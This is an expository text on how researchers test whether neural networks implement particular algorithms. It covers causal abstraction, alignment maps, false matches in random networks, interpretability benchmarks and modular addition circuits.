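Tracing and ablation measure how much a component contributes to an answer. Researchers often want to make the more ambitious claim that a network reaches its answers by following a particular algorithm. This would be a very useful causal law, because even a three-step algorithm can predict a network's behaviour under a huge number of inputs and interventions. But the claim requires a definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm, and under a careless definition every network carries out every algorithm.

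### Matching interventions

The most developed definition is causal abstraction. An algorithm has variables of its own, such as "do the first two objects match?". The researcher proposes which activations correspond to each variable and how to translate their values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects:

translation of (network's state after an intervention) = algorithm's state after the matching intervention

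To carry out an algorithm, a network must agree with it both on ordinary inputs and when someone changes the intermediate steps. Agreement on ordinary inputs isn't enough, because any two correct methods would show it.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the definition with a task that psychologists have used to test abstract thought in children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. A natural algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and then whether the two results agree.

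Their network for this task has 13 variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every unit after the inputs takes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. If pos(z) means z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the first hidden layer computes:

h1 = pos(x1 − x2), h2 = pos(x2 − x1), h3 = pos(x3 − x4), h4 = pos(x4 − x3)

The second hidden layer computes:

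k1 = pos(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = pos(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), k3 = pos(h1 + h2), k4 = pos(h3 + h4)

And the output is:

y = pos(k1 + k2 − 0.99 × k3 − 0.99 × k4)

The network outputs zero for "yes" and a positive number for "no". In the proposed translation, h1 and h2 together represent the algorithm's check of the first pair. The pair matches if h1 and h2 are equal and differs otherwise. The units h3 and h4 represent the check of the second pair in the same way. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

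On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second differs, so the right answer is "no". Suppose a researcher copies h1 and h2 from a run on (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first pair differs, and leaves everything else alone.

| | Input (1, 1, 0, 1) | Same input, with h1 and h2 from (1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| h1, h2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| h3, h4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| k1, k2, k3, k4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
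| Output y | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | no | yes |
| Algorithm's first check | same | different |
| Algorithm's second check | different | different |
| Algorithm's answer | no | yes |

The network and the algorithm both switch from "no" to "yes". When the inputs are all 0 or 1, h1 + h2 is 0 if the first pair of inputs matches and 1 if it differs, and h3 + h4 does the same for the second pair. The rest of the network depends only on these two sums, and outputs 0 when they are equal and 0.01 when they aren't. The network and the algorithm therefore agree on all 16 inputs, and they still agree when either pair of units is patched from any other input.

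This law holds only if the researcher patches the units in pairs and every input is 0 or 1. If the input is (0, 1, 0, 1) and only h1 comes from the other run, h1 and h2 are both 1, which no input produces. The translation maps this to a match, so the algorithm answers "no" while the network answers "yes". The law also fails on (1, 0, 0.001, 0). Both pairs differ, so the answer should be "yes", but the output is about 0.008 and the network answers "no".

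### Searching for the variables

In a trained network, information about one variable usually spreads over many neurons, each of which also carries other information. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to a variable, replace their values with those from another input, apply the map in reverse, and run the rest of the network.

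Distributed alignment search is a method for learning such a map. In its original form it allows only rotations, which describe the same activations using a different set of axes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the procedure, which amounts to repeating three steps:

1. Take two inputs, and run the algorithm on one of them with a chosen variable set to its value on the other. The result is the target answer.
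2. Make the corresponding swap in the network, using the current rotation and a fixed number of coordinates.
3. Adjust the rotation so that the network becomes more likely to give the target answer, and leave the network's own weights unchanged.

The researcher then tests the finished map on new pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patched runs on these pairs in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. In a yes-or-no task, guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

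In earlier work that Geiger and colleagues recount, researchers trained a network on the task with two pairs. They could not match the three-step algorithm to any sets of individual neurons, but they could match it after a rotation.

The method trains the map to make the hypothesis come out true, so a success is weaker evidence if the search had more maps to choose from. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this problem with a second, very simple circuit. It computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step and sends that answer to the output. It also records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses that record. It never checks the second pair separately.

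An alignment map can still find that missing check. If the first pair matches and the answer is "no", the second pair must differ, so the record and the answer together determine the second variable. On (1, 1, 0, 1), the record holds "same" and the answer is "no". To change the first check to "different" without changing the second, the map has to change the record and overwrite the answer with "yes". The circuit then outputs "yes", as the three-step algorithm predicts, but only because the intervention put that answer there. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge a strong intuition that this circuit doesn't implement the algorithm, although it satisfies the definition if such maps are allowed.

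### Any network, any algorithm

Philosophers have worried about this sort of thing for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued, in 1988 and 1992, that simple definitions of computation make it trivially easy for a physical object to count as carrying out a computation. David Chalmers and others replied that a real implementation must reproduce the causal relations between the computation's parts. Sutter and colleagues proved that this requirement isn't enough. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it, under five assumptions:

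- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another, as is true of texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some set of activations that would lead to it.
- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
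- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that replace a variable with a value it takes on another input, perhaps after earlier swaps of the same kind. Researchers normally use interventions of this type.

Its proof constructs a giant lookup table. There are far more real numbers than possible inputs, so a map can give every input its own identifying number in every new coordinate. Each coordinate then trivially contains the value of any variable, since that value can be calculated from the input. With two coordinates, an ordinary run on input A has the code (A, A), and one on input B has (B, B). Copying the first coordinate from the run on B into the run on A gives (B, A).

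No ordinary run has that code, so the map can send it back to any unused activations. The proof picks activations that make the network produce the answer the algorithm requires for that swap. Small changes to the activations don't change the answer, so infinitely many activations lead to each answer, and the map always has unused ones available. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

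The map therefore contains all the information about how the algorithm responds to a swap, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

Their assumptions are fairly weak. They prove that transformers with random weights almost surely give different inputs different activations, at least if the numbers have unlimited precision. In a small trained network, they compared the activations for 1.28 million random inputs and found no two the same. The assumption about reaching every answer can fail in models with large vocabularies, but apparently rarely does. The theorem doesn't establish whether a training procedure could ever find such a map, or whether the map would work on inputs it wasn't trained on.

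### Flexible maps in practice

Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with non-linear maps, which they built from reversible neural networks of various sizes. They began with the task with two pairs, using a network with three hidden layers that got over 99% of answers right. With a non-linear map, accuracy for the three-step algorithm was close to perfect in all three layers. With rotations, it dropped substantially in the third layer, which on its own might suggest that the network has finished with its two intermediate checks by then. The most complex non-linear map reached over 80% accuracy even when the network's weights were random.

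Another of their experiments is more informative because they knew which algorithm each network had learned. The formulas "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" are logically equivalent but have different intermediate steps. The experiment used networks trained to hold the intermediate results of one formula in the second layer, and tested for both. Rotations identified the right formula. In networks trained on the longer formula, it scored about 100% in that layer and the other scored 75%. In networks trained on the shorter one, the scores were about 100% and 65%. With the more flexible non-linear maps, these differences almost completely vanished, so the results no longer showed which algorithm a network had learned.

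Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on indirect object identification, in which a model must name the recipient (Mary, if John gives her a drink). The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Swapping its value should make the model name the other person. Only the two larger models had learned the task. Yet they found non-linear maps that gave 100% interchange intervention accuracy for models with random weights, at every size.

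A model with random weights, which has learned nothing about names or giving, can get a perfect score because the measure counts only patched runs, and the map can change each patched activation to a value that happens to make the model produce the right name. This is a clear example of Joshi and colleagues' warning that an observed effect may reflect the intervention procedure itself. The theorem requires a network that solves the task, but the score doesn't measure whether it does, so anyone reporting the score should also give the unpatched model's accuracy.

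The model with 410 million weights began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training.

| Type of map | Accuracy as training proceeds |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, even with random weights |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Similar, with a noticeable dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Rotation | Close to perfect only at the end, roughly following the model's own performance |

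Simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned the task, which suggests that training makes the variable easier to find and that the complexity of the required map is more informative than the best score. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the result favours linear representations but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may itself supply part of the solution.

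In the main experiments, the test sentences were new, but their names could also appear in the training sentences. The most useful result is in an appendix, where Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the maps on separate sets of names. They found no map that worked for the random model, while for the trained model the non-linear map remained perfect and the rotation did reasonably well. Testing on new sentences alone had not revealed that the match with the random model held only for names used in training, and so had a very small range of invariance.

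### What a match explains

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep a permissive definition of implementation. They argue that even a contrived map has some value on Woodward's view of explanation. It specifies which changes to the network would produce any effect the algorithm predicts, so it gives control, at least in principle.

This is control in Woodward's sense, but it teaches us little about the network. To build a map like the one in the proof, a researcher has to know beforehand what the algorithm outputs for every swap, and could just as well set the network's output to that result directly.

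Geiger and colleagues add that implementation in this minimal sense doesn't guarantee a good explanation. It might be enough for understanding one network, at one moment, on a fixed list of inputs. But people have usually seen only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere, or after more training. The task is also often too open-ended for any list of examples to define completely.

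They give the example of a child who can do the task with two pairs using shapes and faces. If she is using the three-step algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also be able to do the task with arrows. That requires the arrows to feed into the same internal check that she used for faces. A lookup table built from shapes and faces gives no prediction for arrows. The need to predict unseen behaviour therefore limits which maps are acceptable, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right limits to differ between systems and tasks. They cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on new variants of a task.

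They misdescribe the evidence in their reply when they say that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to identify the maps, and that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. This is true of only a few of the experiments. In one, the algorithm for the two-pairs task stores the first object itself instead of checking whether it matches the second, and accuracy stayed at about 50% with every type of map. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm with over 99% accuracy, but got no higher than 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million. The maps also failed for the random language model with new names, and for one of five retrained copies of the 410-million-weight model. Sutter and colleagues think the failure on that copy was probably because they hadn't tuned the training well enough.

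In most of the main experiments, the non-linear maps were learnable and worked on unseen test data, so researchers can't rely on spurious maps being too hard to learn. The argument about prediction doesn't depend on that difficulty, and the experiment with new names supports the argument directly. The experiment also shows that test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in the respect that matters. For example, a claim about how a model handles names in general needs a test on new names.

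*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation but calls for other theories to complement it. One reason is that causal abstraction is all or nothing, which makes it awkward for explanations that are only partly right. Approximate versions of the definition exist, as Geiger and colleagues point out, but choosing between explanations remains hard. If a network follows the three-step algorithm on all inputs but one, an algorithm with that exception written in matches it perfectly. The simpler algorithm may still explain more, because it lets us call the exception a mistake and may predict new cases better.

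### The case for linear maps

If unrestricted maps can match a network to too many algorithms, an obvious response is to allow only linear maps. These include rotations and maps that stretch the activations by different amounts in different directions. One decent reason for this restriction is that rotations picked out the right formula when Sutter and colleagues knew what it was, and the accuracy of rotations on Pythia roughly followed what the model had learned. Another is that later parts of a network can easily use information that is available through a simple weighted sum.

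Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear methods to find variables in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, game playing and grammar. The list is less persuasive than it looks because, as they say, all of this work assumes that linear methods can find the variable if it exists, so the studies could hardly have found one that needs a non-linear map.

Some networks use non-linear representations. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as an order of magnitude along that direction. When a symbol appeared twice, both copies lay along the same line, so no rotation could give each position its own coordinates. Later work disputed another apparent example, a model trained on the board game Othello.

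Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and mention language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Geiger and colleagues, however, knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear representation. Much of this disagreement is about what "non-linear" means. A circle lies in a plane, and distributed alignment search can use a rotation to separate that plane from the other coordinates and then swap it as a whole. The circle is evidence against the idea that every concept has a single direction, but distributed alignment search doesn't assume this.

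The more serious problem is that linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when a model has one direction that distinguishes two groups of inputs and an unrelated direction that controls the output. Some made-up numbers make the paper's thought experiment about grammar easy to follow.

Suppose that a coordinate n determines whether the model continues with "is" (below zero) or "are" (above zero). Another coordinate, g, is −1 when the subject is "the man" and +1 when it is "the woman", and nothing later in the model reads it. Both subjects are singular, so n is −0.5 for both and the model always says "is". Now a researcher takes the diagonal direction halfway between the two coordinates, and copies the component along it from "the woman" into "the man":

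before: g = −1, n = −0.5, so the model says "is"

after: g = 0, n = 0.5, so the model says "are"

The diagonal has turned a difference in g, which the model does not use, into a change in n, which it does use, so the subject's gender only appears to control whether the verb is plural.

In this example, a rotation can transfer at most half of the difference in g. If g were only −0.1 or +0.1, n would rise to −0.4 and the verb would stay singular. A linear map that can also stretch has no such limit.

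Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the groups are compact enough. The map has to magnify the difference between the groups enough to push the model's state over the threshold for a different output, without magnifying small differences within a group so much that they also change the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They then looked for false matches in real models, using a rotation followed by an arbitrary reversible linear map on just two of the coordinates. In Pythia 1B, this was enough to make the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was plural. That result is implausible, and the unpatched model doesn't behave that way.

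Their other main example is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. Researchers had proposed in an interpretability benchmark that Llama 3.1 8B computes a "carry the one" variable when it adds numbers such as 27 and 64. If it does, patching in the variable's value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map appeared to find it and scored well on held-out problems. The model gets over 99% of these sums right, so checking its accuracy would have raised no suspicion.

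Three further checks suggest that the match was false. First, Sutter and colleagues moved the model's state around the learned plane and recorded the answers. The two groups of inputs differed along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. In subject-verb agreement, where the model does use the variable (whether the subject is singular or plural), the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own answers. Second, they deleted the whole plane, and accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%. Self-repair could hide a larger contribution, so this check isn't decisive by itself. Third, they could make the same "carry" signal add or subtract amounts other than ten, which would be very strange if the model used that signal as the carry variable in its sums.

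## Tests on networks where the right answer is known

Nobody knows for certain how Llama adds 27 and 64, so the case against its "carry" variable rests on indirect evidence. Researchers can test a method more directly on a network whose mechanism they already know. A computer can check every candidate explanation of a very small network. Researchers can also train a chosen mechanism into a network and see whether the method finds it, or apply the method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

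### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation of a network's behaviour. They call this property identifiability, a term borrowed from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation fits the evidence, apart from harmless variants of it.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it until it computed XOR perfectly and then looked for explanations using the field's two main strategies.

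One strategy started from the circuit. The researchers tested every possible sub-network by deleting everything outside it, and called it a perfect circuit if it still computed XOR without errors. They then tried to label each neuron in the circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose outputs matched the neuron's activations. The other strategy started from the algorithm. The researchers took a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect only if the interchange intervention accuracy was 100%.

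The first strategy found 85 perfect circuits in this one network. Each had 535.8 valid labellings on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The second strategy tested only two formulas, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

They repeated the search on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanations. No network had exactly one explanation when the search started from circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one when it started from algorithms. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that used most of the network.

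Training made some difference to the number of explanations. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer, although the decline stopped at about four gates. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but each circuit then had so many more labellings that the total rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate.

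### Rival explanations and different wordings

These counts matter only if the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations of the same behaviour incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different neurons. When labelling circuits, they ignored differences that came from swapping the names 0 and 1.

Some formulas that differ only in wording still passed the test. In another XOR network they tested all 56 formulas within a size limit, and four fitted. One computes "not both inputs are 1" and "at least one input is 1", and outputs 1 if both statements are true. Another computes "both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1", and outputs 1 if both statements are false. The second formula is the first with its intermediate values negated, and it fits the same neurons. The two predict the same output for every swap, so they express the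 same causal claim.

A stricter standard is that two explanations are rivals if they predict different results for some intervention. Two labellings of a circuit in the same network meet this standard. They agree on the values of the two neurons in the second hidden layer, P and Q:

| Inputs | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

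Under one labelling, the output is the opposite of P, and Q does nothing. Under the other, the output is 1 only if Q is 1 and P is 0. Both labellings fit every row of the table, and they disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens on ordinary inputs. A researcher could create this case by running the network on (0, 1) and copying in Q from a run on (1, 1). The output should stay at 1 under the first labelling and drop to 0 under the second, so at most one of them is right.

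The search accepted both because it fitted the labels to activations on ordinary inputs. Further interventions could probably eliminate many of the 45,500 labellings in the main example. The search that starts from algorithms already uses such interventions, and it left far fewer candidates, with an average of 2.7 algorithms per network, placed in about 10 ways. The two searches cover different sets of explanations, so their counts aren't directly comparable, but even the more demanding search rarely left just one explanation.

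*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a simple example to show why the choice of intervention matters. A network copies its input X to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either copy is enough, so three circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. But if the researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, which the circuit with only B fails to predict. Setting B to 1 when X is 0 likewise rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the correct circuit, the one with both.

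The interventions to try are obvious in this example. In a large network, a backup component may act only on certain prompts, and nobody has a general way to find the interventions that would reveal it.

### Networks with a built-in mechanism

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. Because the program determines what every part of the transformer does, researchers can check an interpretability method's answer against the program. According to the paper, nobody is ever likely to compile a full language model this way.

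Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled transformers look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two concepts share directions in the activations, as they often seem to in trained networks. A method that works on a compiled network might therefore fail on a normal one. To address this, they trained 86 small transformers to carry out known algorithms: 85 small programs and a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

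Their training procedure repeats three steps:

1. Swap one variable of the algorithm for its value on another input, and make the matching swap in the network. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's.
2. Swap the activation of a component that has no role in the algorithm. Adjust the weights so that this leaves the answer unchanged.
3. Run the network normally, and adjust the weights to make the answer correct.

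An earlier version of the procedure lacked the second step. Networks trained that way had perfect interchange intervention accuracy on the components in the planned circuit, but other components still affected their answers, so perfect accuracy does not guarantee that the rest of the network is idle.

Even in these networks, the "right answer" depends on the type of intervention. In the 16 networks that Gupta and colleagues studied most closely, replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with those from another input, or with their average, had almost no effect. But in one network, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero ablation is unreliable. Both explanations may be partly right, since training used only swaps and so didn't prepare the networks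 for zeroed activations.

They used the 16 networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. The best was ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which works backwards through the network and removes each connection whose effect under patching is below a threshold. Previous comparisons, which used circuits that people had found by hand, showed no clear difference between ACDC and a method that learns which components to keep, but ACDC was clearly better on these networks. Plain attribution patching did badly, but a version that measures the slope at several points between the old and new activations, instead of at one, did about as well as ACDC.

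*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark of interpretability methods, scores methods on a model trained in the same way on indirect object identification. Each method ranks all the model's connections by importance. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and guessing should give about 0.5.

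| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching of connections, slopes at several points | 0.71 to 0.81 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of connections, one slope | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Attribution patching of whole components, one slope | 0.30 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |

Most methods that work with connections did much better than guessing but were far from perfect. A score of 0.81 means the method ranks a false connection above a true one about a fifth of the time. These figures come from a single model, and the random ranking's score was 0.06 away from its expected value, so small differences between methods mean little.

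Surprisingly, exact patching did worse than attribution patching, which approximates it. Mueller and colleagues mention two possible reasons: they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each connection separately, which can miss joint effects. Attribution patching also treats connections separately, so the smaller number of examples seems the better explanation.

The same method had the best score on GPT-2 small, where nobody knows the true circuit. The benchmark measures faithfulness there, meaning how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Mueller and colleagues averaged the gap between the circuit's faithfulness and the full model's over circuits of many sizes. The gap was 0.02 for exact patching and 0.75 for random circuits. So a method can find very faithful circuits in one model and fail to recover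 a known circuit in another, which makes faithfulness alone weak evidence that a method finds the true mechanism. Because the two tests used different models, they don't show that faithful circuits are usually wrong.

*MIB* also tests methods for locating a variable, again in models whose mechanism is unknown. It proposes an algorithm and scores methods by interchange intervention accuracy. For multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, one proposed variable is the position of the right answer. Distributed alignment search reached 91% to 100% for this variable in the best layer of each of three models. For the "carry the one" variable, it reached 65% in Llama 3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma 2 2B, which is no better than chance. Features from sparse autoencoders (discussed below) did no better than individual neurons.

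A low score here could mean that the method failed or that the model has no such variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes later entries to the benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods with non-linear components. But non-linear maps can match even random language models to an algorithm, so the higher scores may not mean that these methods found more real variables.

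### Random networks as controls

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for neural networks. Maps of which pixels influence an image classifier's output can still look sensible after its weights are randomised. Simple classifiers can extract grammatical information from the activations of random networks. Researchers have also found circuits and causal matches in random networks.

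The obvious safeguard is to run the same analysis on random networks and compare the scores. If a researcher uses N random networks:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (N + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

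The paper applies this test to BERT, an older language model, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier was trained on each layer's activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones. It did far better than guessing at every layer. But it also did well on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained model did significantly better than those copies. When the task was to recognise parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, the trained model's middle layers did beat the random networks.

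The information can be present even when the test fails. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers, and the trained model may well use it. The comparison rules out crediting the trained layers with computing something that the words and the architecture would have supplied anyway.

Researchers can choose which parts to randomise, depending on what they want to rule out. One experiment on Pythia 160M tested whether the latitude and longitude of places could be read from the model's activations. The control kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location. Activations after the random layers accounted for about 38%, and activations after the trained layers accounted for slightly more than the word vectors alone.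 So the trained layers add geographical information, but less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

More than one explanation of the same network can beat a random network. In the example with A and B, a random network would rarely compute the right answer, so the circuits with only A or only B would both pass easily. Another common control, which compares a circuit with random sets of connections in the same trained network, has the same limitation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports 75 circuits from pretrained models, including 15 from a single model, and each outperformed 100 random sets of the same size.

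### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders are among the most popular interpretability tools, and random networks pose a problem for them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers then try to describe what each feature responds to, such as mentions of a bridge. Because there are so many features, they usually have a language model write the descriptions. They score each description by how well a language model can use it to recognise the words on which the feature is active.

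In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. As a control, they also gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so no feature could respond consistently to a word.

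The descriptions scored about as well for many of the random models as for the trained ones, while the scores for the control were close to chance. The autoencoder also often reproduced the activations of random and trained models with similar accuracy. A high average score therefore can't show that the features come from anything the model learned.

The features themselves differed between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, which fits the idea that features there are more abstract. In the random models, features at every depth mostly responded to one token or a few. A feature that is active only on "Paris" is easy to describe, so it gets a good score. A random network can easily have such features because it still turns different words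 into different activations.

Heap and colleagues found that the scores did not separate features of the text from features of the model's computation, but they stress that sparse autoencoders may still find learned features in trained models.

### Modular addition as a candidate law

The best candidate for a causal law from small networks concerns modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2 because counting starts again after 12. Researchers usually train networks on a larger clock with a prime number of hours, such as 59.

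In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did this. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) summarises their account, which others call the clock algorithm. The network represents each number as an angle, as a clock face does. It adds the angles of a and b by multiplying their sines and cosines, using rules from trigonometry. Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score:

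clock score = cos(k(a + b − c))

Here k sets the angle of each step, which is 30 degrees on a clock face. The score is highest when c is the right answer. The network computes this score for several values of k at once and adds the results.

Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on modular addition don't use the clock algorithm, which limits its range as a law. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes a second method, the pizza algorithm, which also begins with points on a circle. The network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. This gives a point inside the circle, and the network then doubles that point's angle. For 9 and 5, the average lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, halfway out from the centre. That direction is 210 degrees, and doubling it gives 420, or one full turn plus 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.

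Both algorithms give the right answer, but their scores differ:

pizza score = |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the averaged point from the centre. It is 1 when a and b are equal, 0.5 for 9 and 5, and 0 for 9 and 3. Because 9 and 3 are on opposite sides of the clock, their average is at the centre and has no direction, so the network has to use other values of k for such pairs. The pizza algorithm should therefore produce weaker scores at a given k when the two numbers are nearly opposite, and the clock algorithm should not. Researchers can look at a given network's scores to tell which explanation fits it.

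Small design choices can affect which algorithm a network learns. The clock algorithm requires the network to multiply its inputs, whereas the pizza algorithm requires only absolute values, which the simple nonlinear units in an MLP can compute easily. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes*, small transformers learned the pizza algorithm when their attention was constant, meaning that each head always mixed positions in the same proportions. So either law has to include the architecture among its conditions.

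Zhong and colleagues tried every possible input and confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle. This proves the regularity for that network, but it doesn't explain how the MLP does the doubling. *Modular addition without black-boxes* tries to explain this, and describes the MLP as carrying out a kind of numerical integration.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one description covers both clocks and pizzas. The description is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how several remainders can together identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. The networks fit this description only approximately. Each group of neurons boosts a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, with different spacings for different groups, and the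 right answer is the one that all the groups boost. In a pizza network trained on a clock of size 59, one group boosted answers about 3.93 apart.

This is good evidence that the networks have something in common, but the broader law predicts less. Because it fits both clocks and pizzas, it can't on its own predict which pairs of numbers will get weak scores, whereas the pizza formula can. The broader law is the one to use for predicting whether a newly trained network will use evenly spaced answers, but predicting a particular network's scores requires the narrower one.

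### From small networks to large ones

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are drastically different from language models, and that large models might not have the problem of multiple explanations. They found more explanations in larger networks but fewer in networks that learned several tasks. Language models are far larger and also learn many tasks, so these two results suggest opposite predictions for them. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained an image classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. Those layers had only three neurons each, so the network was still very unlike a language model. Even so, the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, and a claim that they do in large models needs justification.

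Each network in *InterpBench* carries out a single algorithm, whereas a language model does many things with the same weights. Gupta and colleagues argue that this makes the benchmark a worst-case check, because a method that fails on such simple networks won't succeed on the most capable models. This is plausible but not certain, because methods that rely on slopes, including plain attribution patching, may have done worse for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary models. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the slopes in their networks were unusually small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores.

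Random controls are easier to apply to large models, because researchers can run them on the model itself. Some, such as shuffling the labels or randomising a single block, take very little compute. Researchers also need to run these controls on large models, because a method that passes on a small network can fail on a larger one. Earlier researchers had found that automatic description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also found that random models scored lower among the smaller models they tested, but the gap was narrower at 6.9 billion weights.

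## Interventions on trained language models

Nobody knows in advance the correct explanation of how an ordinary trained language model works, so researchers have to build one from interventions and then test it with more interventions. In the best-known attempt, researchers looked for the attention heads that make GPT-2 small identify indirect objects, such as answering "Mary" when Mary and John go to the shop and John gives someone a drink.

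### The indirect object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built prompts of this kind from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56. To find the heads responsible, they used path patching, with activations taken from prompts that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, and so no right answer. They first looked for the heads that affect the output directly, then for the heads that affect those, working back towards the input.

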